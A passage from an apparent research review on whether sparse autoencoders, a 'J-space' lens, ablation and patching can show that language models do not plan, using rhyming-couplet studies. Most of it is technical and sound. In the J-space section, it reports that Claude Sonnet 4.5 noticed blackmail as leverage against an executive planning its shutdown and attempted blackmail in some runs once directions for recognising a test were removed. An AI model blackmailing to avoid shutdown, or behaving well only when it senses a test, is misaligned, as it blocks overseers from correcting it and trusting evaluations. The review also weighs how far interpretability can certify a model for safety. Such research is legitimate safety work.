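A larger dictionary helps by adding missing features, but it also combines some features that a smaller one lists separately. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found both kinds when they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Others were combinations, such as an "Einstein" feature that combined "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether a dictionary has a feature for planning may therefore depend on its size, so a team that reports finding none should say which sizes it tried.

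The remainder is partly systematic. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear model could predict about half of the error vector from the original activations. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly have trouble reconstructing the same passages as smaller ones. If planning happens in those passages, a larger dictionary might not reveal it.

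The remainder also appears in attribution graphs, the diagrams Lindsey and colleagues used to trace how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence each other. Each graph contains error nodes, which stand for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An error node has arrows going out to later features but none coming in, so it shows that something outside the dictionary affected the answer but not what produced it. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model moved information from one position to another. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, a graph without a planning feature is weak evidence that the model didn't plan.

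### Tests where the answer is known

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts unlike those used to train the detector. Detectors built on the autoencoders' features did worse than linear probes on the activations. The team then made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least for now.

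This test measured usefulness rather than completeness, but it also bears on whether a dictionary can show that a plan is absent. The activations contained information about harmful intent that a linear probe could use, and some of that information was lost or harder to use after the dictionary had re-described them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries with simpler baselines on a range of probing tasks and found that the dictionaries had no consistent advantage, even under difficult conditions. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* adds that a dictionary's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well it does on tasks that matter. A low reconstruction error is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary would have captured a plan.

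In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from features they had chosen, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. If a planning feature had the same 9% chance of being recovered, failing to find one would lower the probability that a network plans only slightly, from 50% to 48%.

A planner would probably use several features, which makes the dictionary more likely to find at least one. If there were ten features, and the dictionary had an independent 9% chance of finding each, it would miss all ten in 39% of cases, and a null result would lower the probability that the network plans to 28%. However, if the network rarely uses its planner, all ten features will be rare, and the dictionary is likely to miss them together. The 9% figure comes from synthetic data and may be too low or too high for a language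 model. Nobody has measured the rate for planning features.

### Methods that leave less unexplained

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling it afterwards. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task. The remaining circuits were often small enough to understand fully, with neurons that corresponded to natural concepts.

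If a network has few connections, it is harder for a plan to be spread across thousands of neurons. But this sparsity makes a model less capable for its size, and researchers have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. There are early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but unless this method becomes reliable, showing that a sparse model doesn't plan reveals little about the model a company deploys.

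Parameter decomposition splits an existing network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. Braun and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey developed a more scalable version later that year. Both versions aim for simple components that add up to the original weights, most of which are unnecessary on any given input. Because the components add up to the original weights, the method leaves out none of the network's computation, whereas a dictionary of activation features can miss computation that remains in its reconstruction error.

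This moves the difficulty to interpreting the components. One component might be too complicated to understand, or several that look harmless might produce planning together. The method might also classify a component as unnecessary on the tested inputs when it matters on others. Both papers worked mainly with toy models, so nobody knows yet how much these problems would matter in a large language model.

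### Whether plans have to pass through a shared workspace

Certification might not require explaining the whole network if every flexible plan had to pass through a small, readable part of it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) present evidence for such a part in Anthropic's Claude models. They compare it to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once.

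Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for representations of words that the model is ready to output, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the activations would change the model's final activations at the same position and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at that layer. They call the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space. Typically about 25 directions are active at once in the middle layers, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

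Some of the directions represent plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" active at the start of the next line, and it then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light" in the J-space, the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", so this is backward planning.

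One experiment tested whether the J-space is special, using 90 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model first has to identify a spider. A vector for each intermediate idea was built without using the lens, then split into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically had only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Replacing it with the inside part of another idea's vector changed the answer to match that idea in 61% of trials, while replacing the outside part did so in 28%. When the J-space was also held fixed, so that the outside part couldn't act through it, the 28% fell to 6%.

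This experiment supports both sides of the argument about whether interpretability can show that planning is absent. A small part of the activations carried most of the effect on reasoning, which confirms that variance is a bad guide to importance. A dictionary that explained 85% of the variance could in principle have missed that part. But it was readable, and the model seems to have depended on it.

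Removing J-space content had a similarly selective effect. The researchers deleted the ten strongest directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. The most extensive version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Its sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Writing a sonnet requires many other abilities besides rhyme planning, so the decline doesn't show that all of the planning went through the J-space.

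Other computations did not use the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place with no character counts in the J-space. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not affect the line breaks, but the same swap changed the model's answer when someone asked for the count. Where a line should break depends on whether the next word fits, so this may be a small case of look-ahead outside the J-space. However, the experiment tested only the count, not the representation of the next word.

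Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever process the current task requires, and bypasses it for well-practised, automatic computations. Making a new plan for an unfamiliar situation would therefore use the J-space. But they admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it, and they note that one could define "automatic" as whatever doesn't. Flexible planning would then use the J-space by definition, because any planning that bypassed it would count as automatic. A safety argument needs a way to tell which plans are flexible without relying on whether they use the J-space.

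The lens may also fail to clearly show a plan built around an idea that takes several words, because it has directions only for single tokens. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly unreadable, and it is unclear whether those layers contain nothing of the kind it detects or the lens fails there. The lens also lists ideas without showing how they relate. A list with two possible actions would not show whether the model had compared them, so the lens can't distinguish search from look-ahead.

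Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that the J-space's 25 active directions often represent the same thing, so it may hold only one or two coherent ideas per layer. A long plan may therefore not fit at one position. The model could store the plan's steps at different positions and retrieve them through attention, so a monitor would have to read the J-space across the whole text, not just at the point where the model decides.

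A suspicious word in the J-space isn't proof of a plan either. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the model down. "Leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" appeared there before the model wrote anything, which showed that it had noticed the opportunity. Yet it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the internal directions for recognizing a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

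Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space. They say that a misaligned behaviour could bypass it if training had reinforced that behaviour until it became automatic. Researchers could test this by teaching a model a task that requires planning and applying the lens at intervals as training continues. If the plan disappeared from the J-space while other tests showed that the model still relied on it, an empty readout would be weak evidence against any kind of planning that training had often rewarded.

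## Ablation, backup components and self-repair

Probes and feature dictionaries can detect a plan only if they can decode it. Ablation doesn't require decoding the plan. Researchers remove a component they suspect is used for planning, such as an attention head, and check whether the network's behavior changes. If it doesn't, they may conclude that the network does not plan with that component.

This conclusion assumes that the rest of the network keeps working as before when researchers remove a component. In many language models, other components change their output and make up for some or all of the loss, which is called self-repair.

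### Total and direct effects

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's logit is a sum of contributions from individual components, apart from a final normalisation step that rescales the stream.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two effects of replacing a component's output. The total effect is the change in the logit when all later components recompute their outputs from the altered activations. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output. If the normalisation stays fixed, the two are related by

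total effect = direct effect + changes in the contributions of later components

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct word. The direct effect of removing it is −1.0. If later components respond by adding 0.7 more than before, the total effect is only −0.3, and if they add 1.0 more, the total effect is zero. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, so in the last case it would show no change in the logit.

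A total effect of zero can also result from how a later component responds to an earlier one. In one of McGrath and colleagues' toy networks, the later component always subtracts whatever the earlier one adds, so the output is zero with or without the earlier component. In another, the later component is inactive while the earlier one works, but supplies the missing value when the earlier one is ablated. Ablating the earlier component doesn't change the output of either network. It would be reasonable to conclude that the first network doesn't use that component, but the same conclusion would be wrong for the second.

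### When either of two copies is enough

Ablation can fail even if no component changes its behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one to succeed. A chess network might have two heads like this, each supplying the square where the network chooses its first move with information about a future rook move.

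| Heads removed | Does the network find the first move? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| First head | Yes |
| Second head | Yes |
| Both heads | No |

Leela's head L12H12 had a large effect by itself, but another network might have had two copies of it. A team that tested each copy separately would get two null results, even though both take part in planning.

Testing heads in pairs would solve this case. A network with Leela's 360 heads has 64,620 pairs, which is manageable, but it also has about 7.7 million triples and 49 billion sets of five. At a thousand sets per second, testing all the sets of five would take about a year and a half.

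### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found backup components in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, while studying how it completes sentences that name two people and then mention one of them again. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers had found three heads that copy this name to the output. To check that they hadn't missed any similar heads, they removed all three at once. The gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over. Someone who started with this ablation could have concluded that the first three heads hardly mattered.

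Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three heads reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise preserved the answer, they removed the three heads again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The gap then fell by another 0.57, making the total drop about three times as large as when the backups could respond.

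Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The network would then have learned to cope with missing parts. They didn't know whether other models would have backups too.

### Self-repair in other models

McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in a model with seven billion weights that had been trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a baseball player plays, and ablated one whole layer at a time. When they ablated a middle layer, the rest of the network reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit of the model's preferred answer. Part of this came from later attention layers that contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower this logit and now lowered it less.

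Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow test. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the network overcompensated, so the correct word scored higher without the head than with it.

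Some of this repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it, the change in the logit is

(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × direct effect

This formula applies when nothing else responds. With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of −0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. A 2% difference in scale would hide more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat this figure as rough.

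They also traced some repair to small numbers of neurons in the last MLP layer. These neurons normally subtract from what a head contributes, and they subtract less after the head is removed. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens studied, so a team couldn't control for this repair with one fixed list of neurons.

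Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is often tolerable for researchers looking for a circuit. These researchers only need to sort components into important and unimportant ones, and ablating a component still has some effect when the network only partly repairs the loss. This is less reassuring for a claim that a network doesn't plan, because a planning component whose ablation has only a small effect looks much like an unimportant one. Rushing and Nanda also warn that repair may be complete on narrow sets of inputs, and tests for planning tend to use narrow sets, such as chess puzzles or couplets.

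These figures also don't measure how often ablation misses planning, because they cover only the repair of direct effects. A component has a direct effect only on the token predicted at its own position, so a representation of "rabbit" at a line break can influence a word eight tokens later only through other components.

### Dormant backups and standing opposition

Gong and colleagues proved that a network can contain a dormant backup that looks exactly like a useless component until the primary component is removed. The two have the same activations, the same effect when ablated alone and the same sensitivity of the output to small changes.

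Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair doesn't usually involve a component waking up. They asked four language models, each with seven to nine billion weights, to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the answer. The researchers varied that signal in steps and measured how much later components contributed to the correct answer. They fitted a straight line:

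contribution = *a* + *γλ*

Here *λ* is 1 when the signal has its normal value, 0 when it favours neither answer, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so those units oppose the signal all the time. Removing the signal ends this opposition, which looks like repair from the outside.

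On this account, the intact network already contains the coupling that produces the repair, and the researchers could partly predict its strength from the weights. But ablating each unit alone could still miss this coupling. For example, a unit with *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = −0.5 contributes nothing when *λ* is 1 and 0.5 when *λ* is 0, so it appears useless until the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their units because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and components that compensate for a lost plan may not follow the same rule.

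### Self-repair in larger models

Most of the models in these studies are small by current standards. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six models from the Pythia family, which share the same training data, on the "Mary and John" task. They ablated enough name-copying heads to directly reduce the logit gap by 0.5. In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, the rest of the network made up for the whole reduction. In the largest, with 12 billion, the gap at the output still fell by about 0.38.

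This is partly because the small model has heads that strongly suppress the answer but do so less when support for it weakens. In the large model, these heads suppress the answer much less to begin with, so there is less suppression to remove.

If this pattern holds for other tasks, ablation may be more trustworthy in large models than the early work on GPT-2 suggested. But the large model still had backups. In a second experiment, an ablation with a direct effect of about 0.85 reduced its logit gap by only 0.58, and the reduction rose to 0.88 when the backups were held at their original outputs. Gupta and colleagues also needed 34 heads to account for 90% of the heads' positive responses in the model with 12 billion weights, compared with one head in the model with a billion, and it would be hard to identify all 34 by ablating heads one at a time. The study covers a single task that requires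 no planning, and nobody has shown that the trend continues in models much larger than these.

### Five heads that carry a rhyme

Ma and Rui studied a case that does involve planning. In Gemma-3-27B, information about the coming rhyme passes through the line break in a couplet. To find the attention heads that bring it there, they used pairs of prompts that called for different rhymes, such as a first line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They replaced individual heads' outputs at the line break with the same heads' outputs from the other prompt, then checked which word the second line rhymed with.

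No single head in the 19 layers tested had a measurable effect. The next experiment jointly replaced the few heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word.

| What they replaced at the line break | Completions that switched rhyme |
|---|---|
| Any single head | No measurable effect |
| Top three heads | Almost none |
| Top five heads | 46% |
| The whole residual stream, at the best layer | 63% |

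The top three heads would have seemed the most likely to carry the rhyme, since almost all of their attention from the line break goes to the rhyme word. A team that tested only those three could have reported that they don't carry it. Ma and Rui found the effect because their ranking happened to put five heads that work together at the top. Random sets of heads had no effect.

This experiment used patching rather than ablation, and its result may not be an example of self-repair. The remaining heads still supplied the original rhyme, which may have determined the output until enough heads supplied the new one. Ma and Rui didn't test this explanation. Their percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, but the difference between patching three heads and five is large.

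Replacing more heads did not always strengthen the effect. In a stricter version of the experiment, replacing five heads switched 57% of the completions, but replacing 15 switched only 32%. A test on a large group of heads can therefore also underestimate what a smaller group does.

### What replaces the removed output

A network can't run with a component's output missing, so every ablation replaces that output with another value. The choice of value affects the result.

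Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output's usual average as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. Zero ablation can also change the length of the residual stream considerably. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed one head in a small Pythia model, the correct word's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been adding to it. Only normalisation could have caused this, because nothing else came after that head.

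Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes what varies between those inputs and keeps what they share. Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' original set repeated a name, and the average would have preserved that fact, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. A test for planning could have the same problem. If every puzzle in the reference set ends with a rook moving to h4, the average contains the plan to make that move, and the ablation won't remove it.

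Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produces on a different input. The component really produces this value, but it may not fit the activations around it. The value also depends on the input it came from, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements for each prompt. The ablation removes nothing if the other input calls for the same plan, and it inserts a rival plan instead of removing the original if that input calls for a different one.

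All three methods can create combinations of activations that no input could produce. Rushing and Nanda point out that the models were never trained on such states, and that some apparent self-repair may just be a side effect of them. For the same reason, a drop in performance may mean that the component was doing something useful, or only that the rest of the network couldn't handle the inserted value.

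### Removing a concept instead of a component

A researcher who doesn't know which components hold a plan can try to erase the plan from the activations. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for any labelled concept, such as the planned rhyme word. It changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same for every value of the concept. No linear probe can then achieve a lower log loss than one that ignores the activations.

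This guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear functions, such as a transformer's MLP layers. In the earlier example of a move stored as the exclusive-or of two bits, the bits average (0.5, 0.5) whichever move the network plans. LEACE would therefore leave the activations unchanged, and an MLP layer could still recover the move from them. A team that saw no change in behaviour might conclude that the network doesn't use the planned move, even though LEACE had removed nothing.

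Even a linearly encoded plan might survive erasure at one layer, because later layers could work out the planned rhyme again from the first line of the couplet, which is still in the text. Applying the method at every layer would address this for linear encodings. The guarantee covers only inputs like those used to compute the erasure, and only the concept the researcher labelled.

### Freezing, path patching and joint ablation

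Researchers can prevent self-repair by freezing later components at their outputs from the original run. But the plan was present in that run, so a later head may already have copied the planned word from the ablated component. Freezing that head preserves the copy, and the ablation may again have no visible effect. Freezing everything is therefore a poor test of components that work through others, as planning components usually do. Freezing only the backups avoids this problem, but researchers must first identify them. Freezing only the normalisation, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, is easier but prevents only the repair that normalisation causes.

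Path patching replaces a component's output only along chosen routes to later components or to the final output, while other routes carry the original value. This disturbs the network less than ablating the whole component and can show where information travels. But a null result applies only to the routes tested. If a plan can reach the output by either of two routes, patching only one will not reveal the plan. A network also has far more routes than components, so there are more to test.

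Joint ablation deals with redundancy directly if the team removes the right set of components. Gong and colleagues offer a way to find that set. They remove a known component or group, then look for others whose ablation now matters more. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But when they started from the wrong three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is no better than chance. The method therefore needs a primary component to start from, and a team that has found no sign of planning doesn't have one. It also worked less well on other mechanisms, where its rankings agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair.

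Trying sets at random isn't a good substitute. Wang and colleagues checked their account of GPT-2 small by removing the same heads from their proposed circuit and from the full model. With random sets, the two responded similarly, and the circuit looked complete. When a search built up sets by adding one head at a time to increase the mismatch, it found some for which the responses differed by up to 87% of the original logit gap. Even this kind of search can fail if it relies only on changes in the network's behaviour. In the two-copy example, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so the first step gives no sign that either copy matters.

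A team can avoid choosing sets of heads by replacing the entire residual stream at one position, as Ma and Rui did for their 63% figure. This replaces everything stored there, however many components produced it. It is a sensible first test, because if it has no effect, testing the heads at that position one by one is unlikely to find more. But the network may store a second copy of the plan at another position. The team could replace several positions together, but the more it replaces, the less it can learn about planning from the result. Replacing every position amounts to running the network on a different input, which can change the output whether or not the network plans.

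## Rhyming couplets: one task, conflicting verdicts

Five studies, including Ma and Rui's, seem to reach contradictory conclusions about whether language models choose a rhyme before they write the line.

Lindsey and colleagues found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the same first line about the carrot and found no planning. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered 23 models and called implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as one billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights plan forwards but hardly backwards. Ma and Rui could decode the rhyme at the line break in many models, but found only one that used it there.

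| Study | What counts as planning | Test and position | Couplets tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | An early representation of the rhyme word that shapes the line | Suppressing or adding word features at the line break | A few examples, one model | The rhyme and earlier words changed |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature that promotes a later word; suppressing it changes the next word and one in between, and removes the later word | Suppressing features before each word of the second line | One prompt, one model | No planning |
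| Maar and colleagues | An early representation that causes the rhyme and leads to words that make it likelier | Adding a vector at the last word or the line break | 20 test lines for each of ten rhymes, 23 models | Last word works in all models, line break clearly in two sizes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | An early representation that causes the rhyme and a context that suits it | Swapping rhyme features at the end of the first line | 985 first lines, up to 100 traced per model, five models | About 40% switch rhyme in the larger models, but the context doesn't favour the new rhyme |
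| Ma and Rui | Replacing an activation redirects the rhyme | Patching the last word and the line break | Five prompt pairs with 20 completions each, 14 models | Line break works only in Gemma-3-27B (63%) |

The Claude result has the least data behind it. Maar and colleagues recount that suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write "His hunger was a powerful habit", and that adding a representation of "green" made it write "green", which doesn't rhyme. They object that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, which outsiders can't reproduce.

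### Where the models hold the rhyme

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "king". For each family they used 85 first lines to compute an average activation at one position, and 20 more for testing. The steering vector for changing one rhyme to another is

1.5 × (average for the new family − average for the original family)

They added this vector at that one position and had the model write 50 completions for each test line, which gave 1,000 couplets for each of 20 pairs of families.

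Steering the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. The new rhyme then appeared about as often as a correct rhyme normally did, except in the models that rhymed worst to begin with. Steering the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Ma and Rui got the same pattern from patching. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word was very effective in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% (95% interval: 48% to 78%). In the other 13 models, the upper end of the interval for the line break never exceeded 21%. But patching the last word switched the rhyme in up to 74% of completions in Qwen3-32B and 86% in Llama-3.1-70B. Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors on the largest model of each family and again found an effect at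 the line break only in Gemma-3-27B, this time of 85% to 95%.

So the data don't conflict. "Universal" describes steering at the last word, and "only Gemma-3-27B" describes steering at the line break. Ma and Rui also didn't test Gemma 2. Steering at the line break works in Gemma-2-9B too, so a model doesn't need 27 billion weights to use the line break.

Their probes had suggested that models use the line break much more widely. In Gemma-3, for example, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word better than probes at the next token, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may encode the rhyme simply because it attends to the rhyme word, without any later computation reading it from there.

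Even in Gemma-3-27B, neither the last word nor the line break is indispensable. When Maar and colleagues blocked all attention to both, the model rhymed badly. It still rhymed well when they blocked only one, although its lines led up to their rhymes best when both were available. Ablating the line break alone could therefore have given a null result in the one model where Ma and Rui found that it matters.

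Ma and Rui's null results support the claim that, in 13 models and on five pairs of prompts, a rhyme stored at the line break has at most a modest effect on the output, but they don't show that the effect is zero. When Ma and Rui patched every layer at the line break, three Qwen3 models switched rhyme in 7% of completions, with intervals from 3% to 14%. These intervals exclude zero, although Ma and Rui write that only Gemma-3-27B's does. The switches could be accidental rhymes or a weak real effect.

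The null results also don't show that these models fail to plan, because the models may store the plan at the last word. Ma and Rui didn't measure backward planning in any model, because their prompts already contained the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and they scored only the rhyme at the end. Even their positive result for Gemma-3-27B is therefore evidence only of forward planning.

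### Planning, or looking back at the rhyme word

The disagreement over the last word is about how to describe it. Maar and colleagues count successful steering there as evidence of forward planning. Ma and Rui say most models "condition on" the rhyme word throughout the line, which sounds like an alternative to planning. But they formally define a planning site as a place where replacing an activation redirects the rhyme, and that definition would include the last word too.

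Successful steering alone is not enough to call this planning. In the lowest layers, the activation at a word encodes little more than that word, so replacing "fright" with "fear" there is almost the same as editing the prompt. Four of the five successful last-word patches that Ma and Rui print as examples come from layers 0 to 2. A model that generated the line without planning, and used the earlier word only when it reached the rhyme, would respond to such a patch the same way as a model that planned.

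But looking back doesn't exclude planning either. Halfway through the line, a model could look back at "fright", work out what kind of word must end the line, and choose the next few words to suit it. It would be recomputing its plan at each token instead of storing it at the line break. The test for planning is whether the rhyme affects the words before the rhyming one.

Maar and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind in Gemma-2-9B. One couplet begins with a house built of "reddish brick", and the model continues "And stood for years, enduring". It then normally prefers "every trick", but when steered towards words like "pain" it prefers "sun and rain". In an unsteered run, the researchers replaced the outputs of just two attention heads at this point with their outputs from the steered run. This recovered 89% of the effect of steering on the choice between the two continuations. In three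 other couplets it recovered between 59% and 93%. The two heads attend to earlier text, the last word of the first line and the line break, and the information they carry forward changes words before the rhyme.

The researchers picked these four couplets at points where steering made a large difference, so they don't show how often this happens. The heads also usually matter only towards the end of the line.

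Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar but later process in the larger Qwen-3 models. The model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that signal an approaching line ending activate and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, from which it copies the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified these features early in the line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two tokens early. When they suppressed the features, rhyming accuracy fell below 20% on couplets the models had rhymed correctly.

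A model that looks back only just before the final word is improvising, while one that looks back three words earlier and changes those words based on the result is planning over a short distance. Both differ from choosing "rabbit" before the line begins, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do. But as Maar and colleagues point out, the Claude study didn't analyse activations at the last word of the first line, so nobody knows whether Claude also depends on looking back.

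### Two tests of whether the line prepares for its rhyme

The sharpest disagreement is over backward planning. Maar and colleagues found it in every model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen found little. Yet both groups tested Qwen-3 models, and both counted planning as backward only if the earlier words made the rhyme easier to reach.

In a regeneration test, Maar and colleagues took a second line that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word, and had the model supply a new one without the first line of the couplet. The input then contains no rhyme to match, so if the model still tends to end the line with "trick" or a word that rhymes with it, the earlier words in the line must be making that ending more likely. Every model did this more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other rhyme families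 appeared. Lines written under steering towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

Hanna and Ameisen first changed the rhyme by suppressing the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and amplifying those for another. In the models with eight and 14 billion weights, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting words that shared only the vowel. The 14-billion model normally rhymes correctly about 60% of the time. They then removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering, and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme while writing the steered line, it should have reached the rhyme more often from that line, but it did so about equally often from both.

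| | Regeneration test | Hanna and Ameisen's test |
|---|---|---|
| First line of the couplet | Removed | Kept |
| Steering while the model supplies the last word | Off | On |
| Comparison | New rhyme against chance | New rhyme after the steered line against new rhyme after the original line |
| Likely error | Counts a shared topic as preparation | Misses preparation that steering makes unnecessary |

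The regeneration test can indicate planning where there is none. If a first line ends in "night", the second may well mention stars or darkness because of the topic, and those words make "light" a likely ending even if the model never thought ahead. Steering reduces this problem because the first line's topic no longer matches the target rhyme. But a steering vector averaged over lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" may carry meaning as well as sound. One steered line reads "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The word "golden" prepares for "light", but the vector might have produced it by pushing the whole line toward the topic of brightness.

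Hanna and Ameisen's test can miss real preparation. While the steering is on, the model can take the new rhyme directly from the end of the first line, so it needs less help from the words in between. A helpful context might then make no visible difference. They also report that their method of finding rhyme features has only moderate recall, so they probably steered with an incomplete set.

Hanna and Ameisen also ran a version without steering. After the steered line, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% after the original line. The gap could mean each line favours its own rhyme, but they had selected couplets that the models rhymed correctly, which guarantees a high score for the original lines.

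The two groups also use different thresholds. Maar and colleagues require only a result above chance, while Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lack *strong* backward planning. Both could be right if a model's earlier words only slightly favour the rhyme. One could test this by removing the first line, turning the steering off, and measuring how often the new rhyme follows the steered line and how often the original. Building the vectors from lines on matched topics would control for meaning. Neither group has reported this comparison.

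For now, Hanna and Ameisen's null result supports only the claim that, in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights, changing the rhyme features they identified didn't produce lines that made the new rhyme detectably easier to reach. The features may still have influenced the line, because in the two larger models, changing these features altered the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did.

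A small minority of couplets also showed signs of planning over a short phrase, with a feature for a word such as "night" becoming active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used these features to steer the models' continuations of children's stories. In the 14-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the outputs contained the word, remained coherent and had earlier words adapted to it, as in "a recurring dream". That was the best result of any model, so this kind of planning exists but is unreliable.

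### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen found much clearer backward planning in a simpler task, in which a model completes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose between "a" and "an", the model has to anticipate the noun, here "accountant". They used 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". The language model Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and Hanna and Ameisen checked them by hand.

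Only the models with 14 billion weights or more reliably chose "an". The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always chose "a". In the 14-billion model, features for "accountant" activate features for saying "an". Setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold on examples the model had got wrong made it much more likely. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help.

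A feature for "accountant" might directly make the word "an" more likely. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the noun features while freezing all the others. The effect was much weaker than without freezing, so most of it normally passes through later features.

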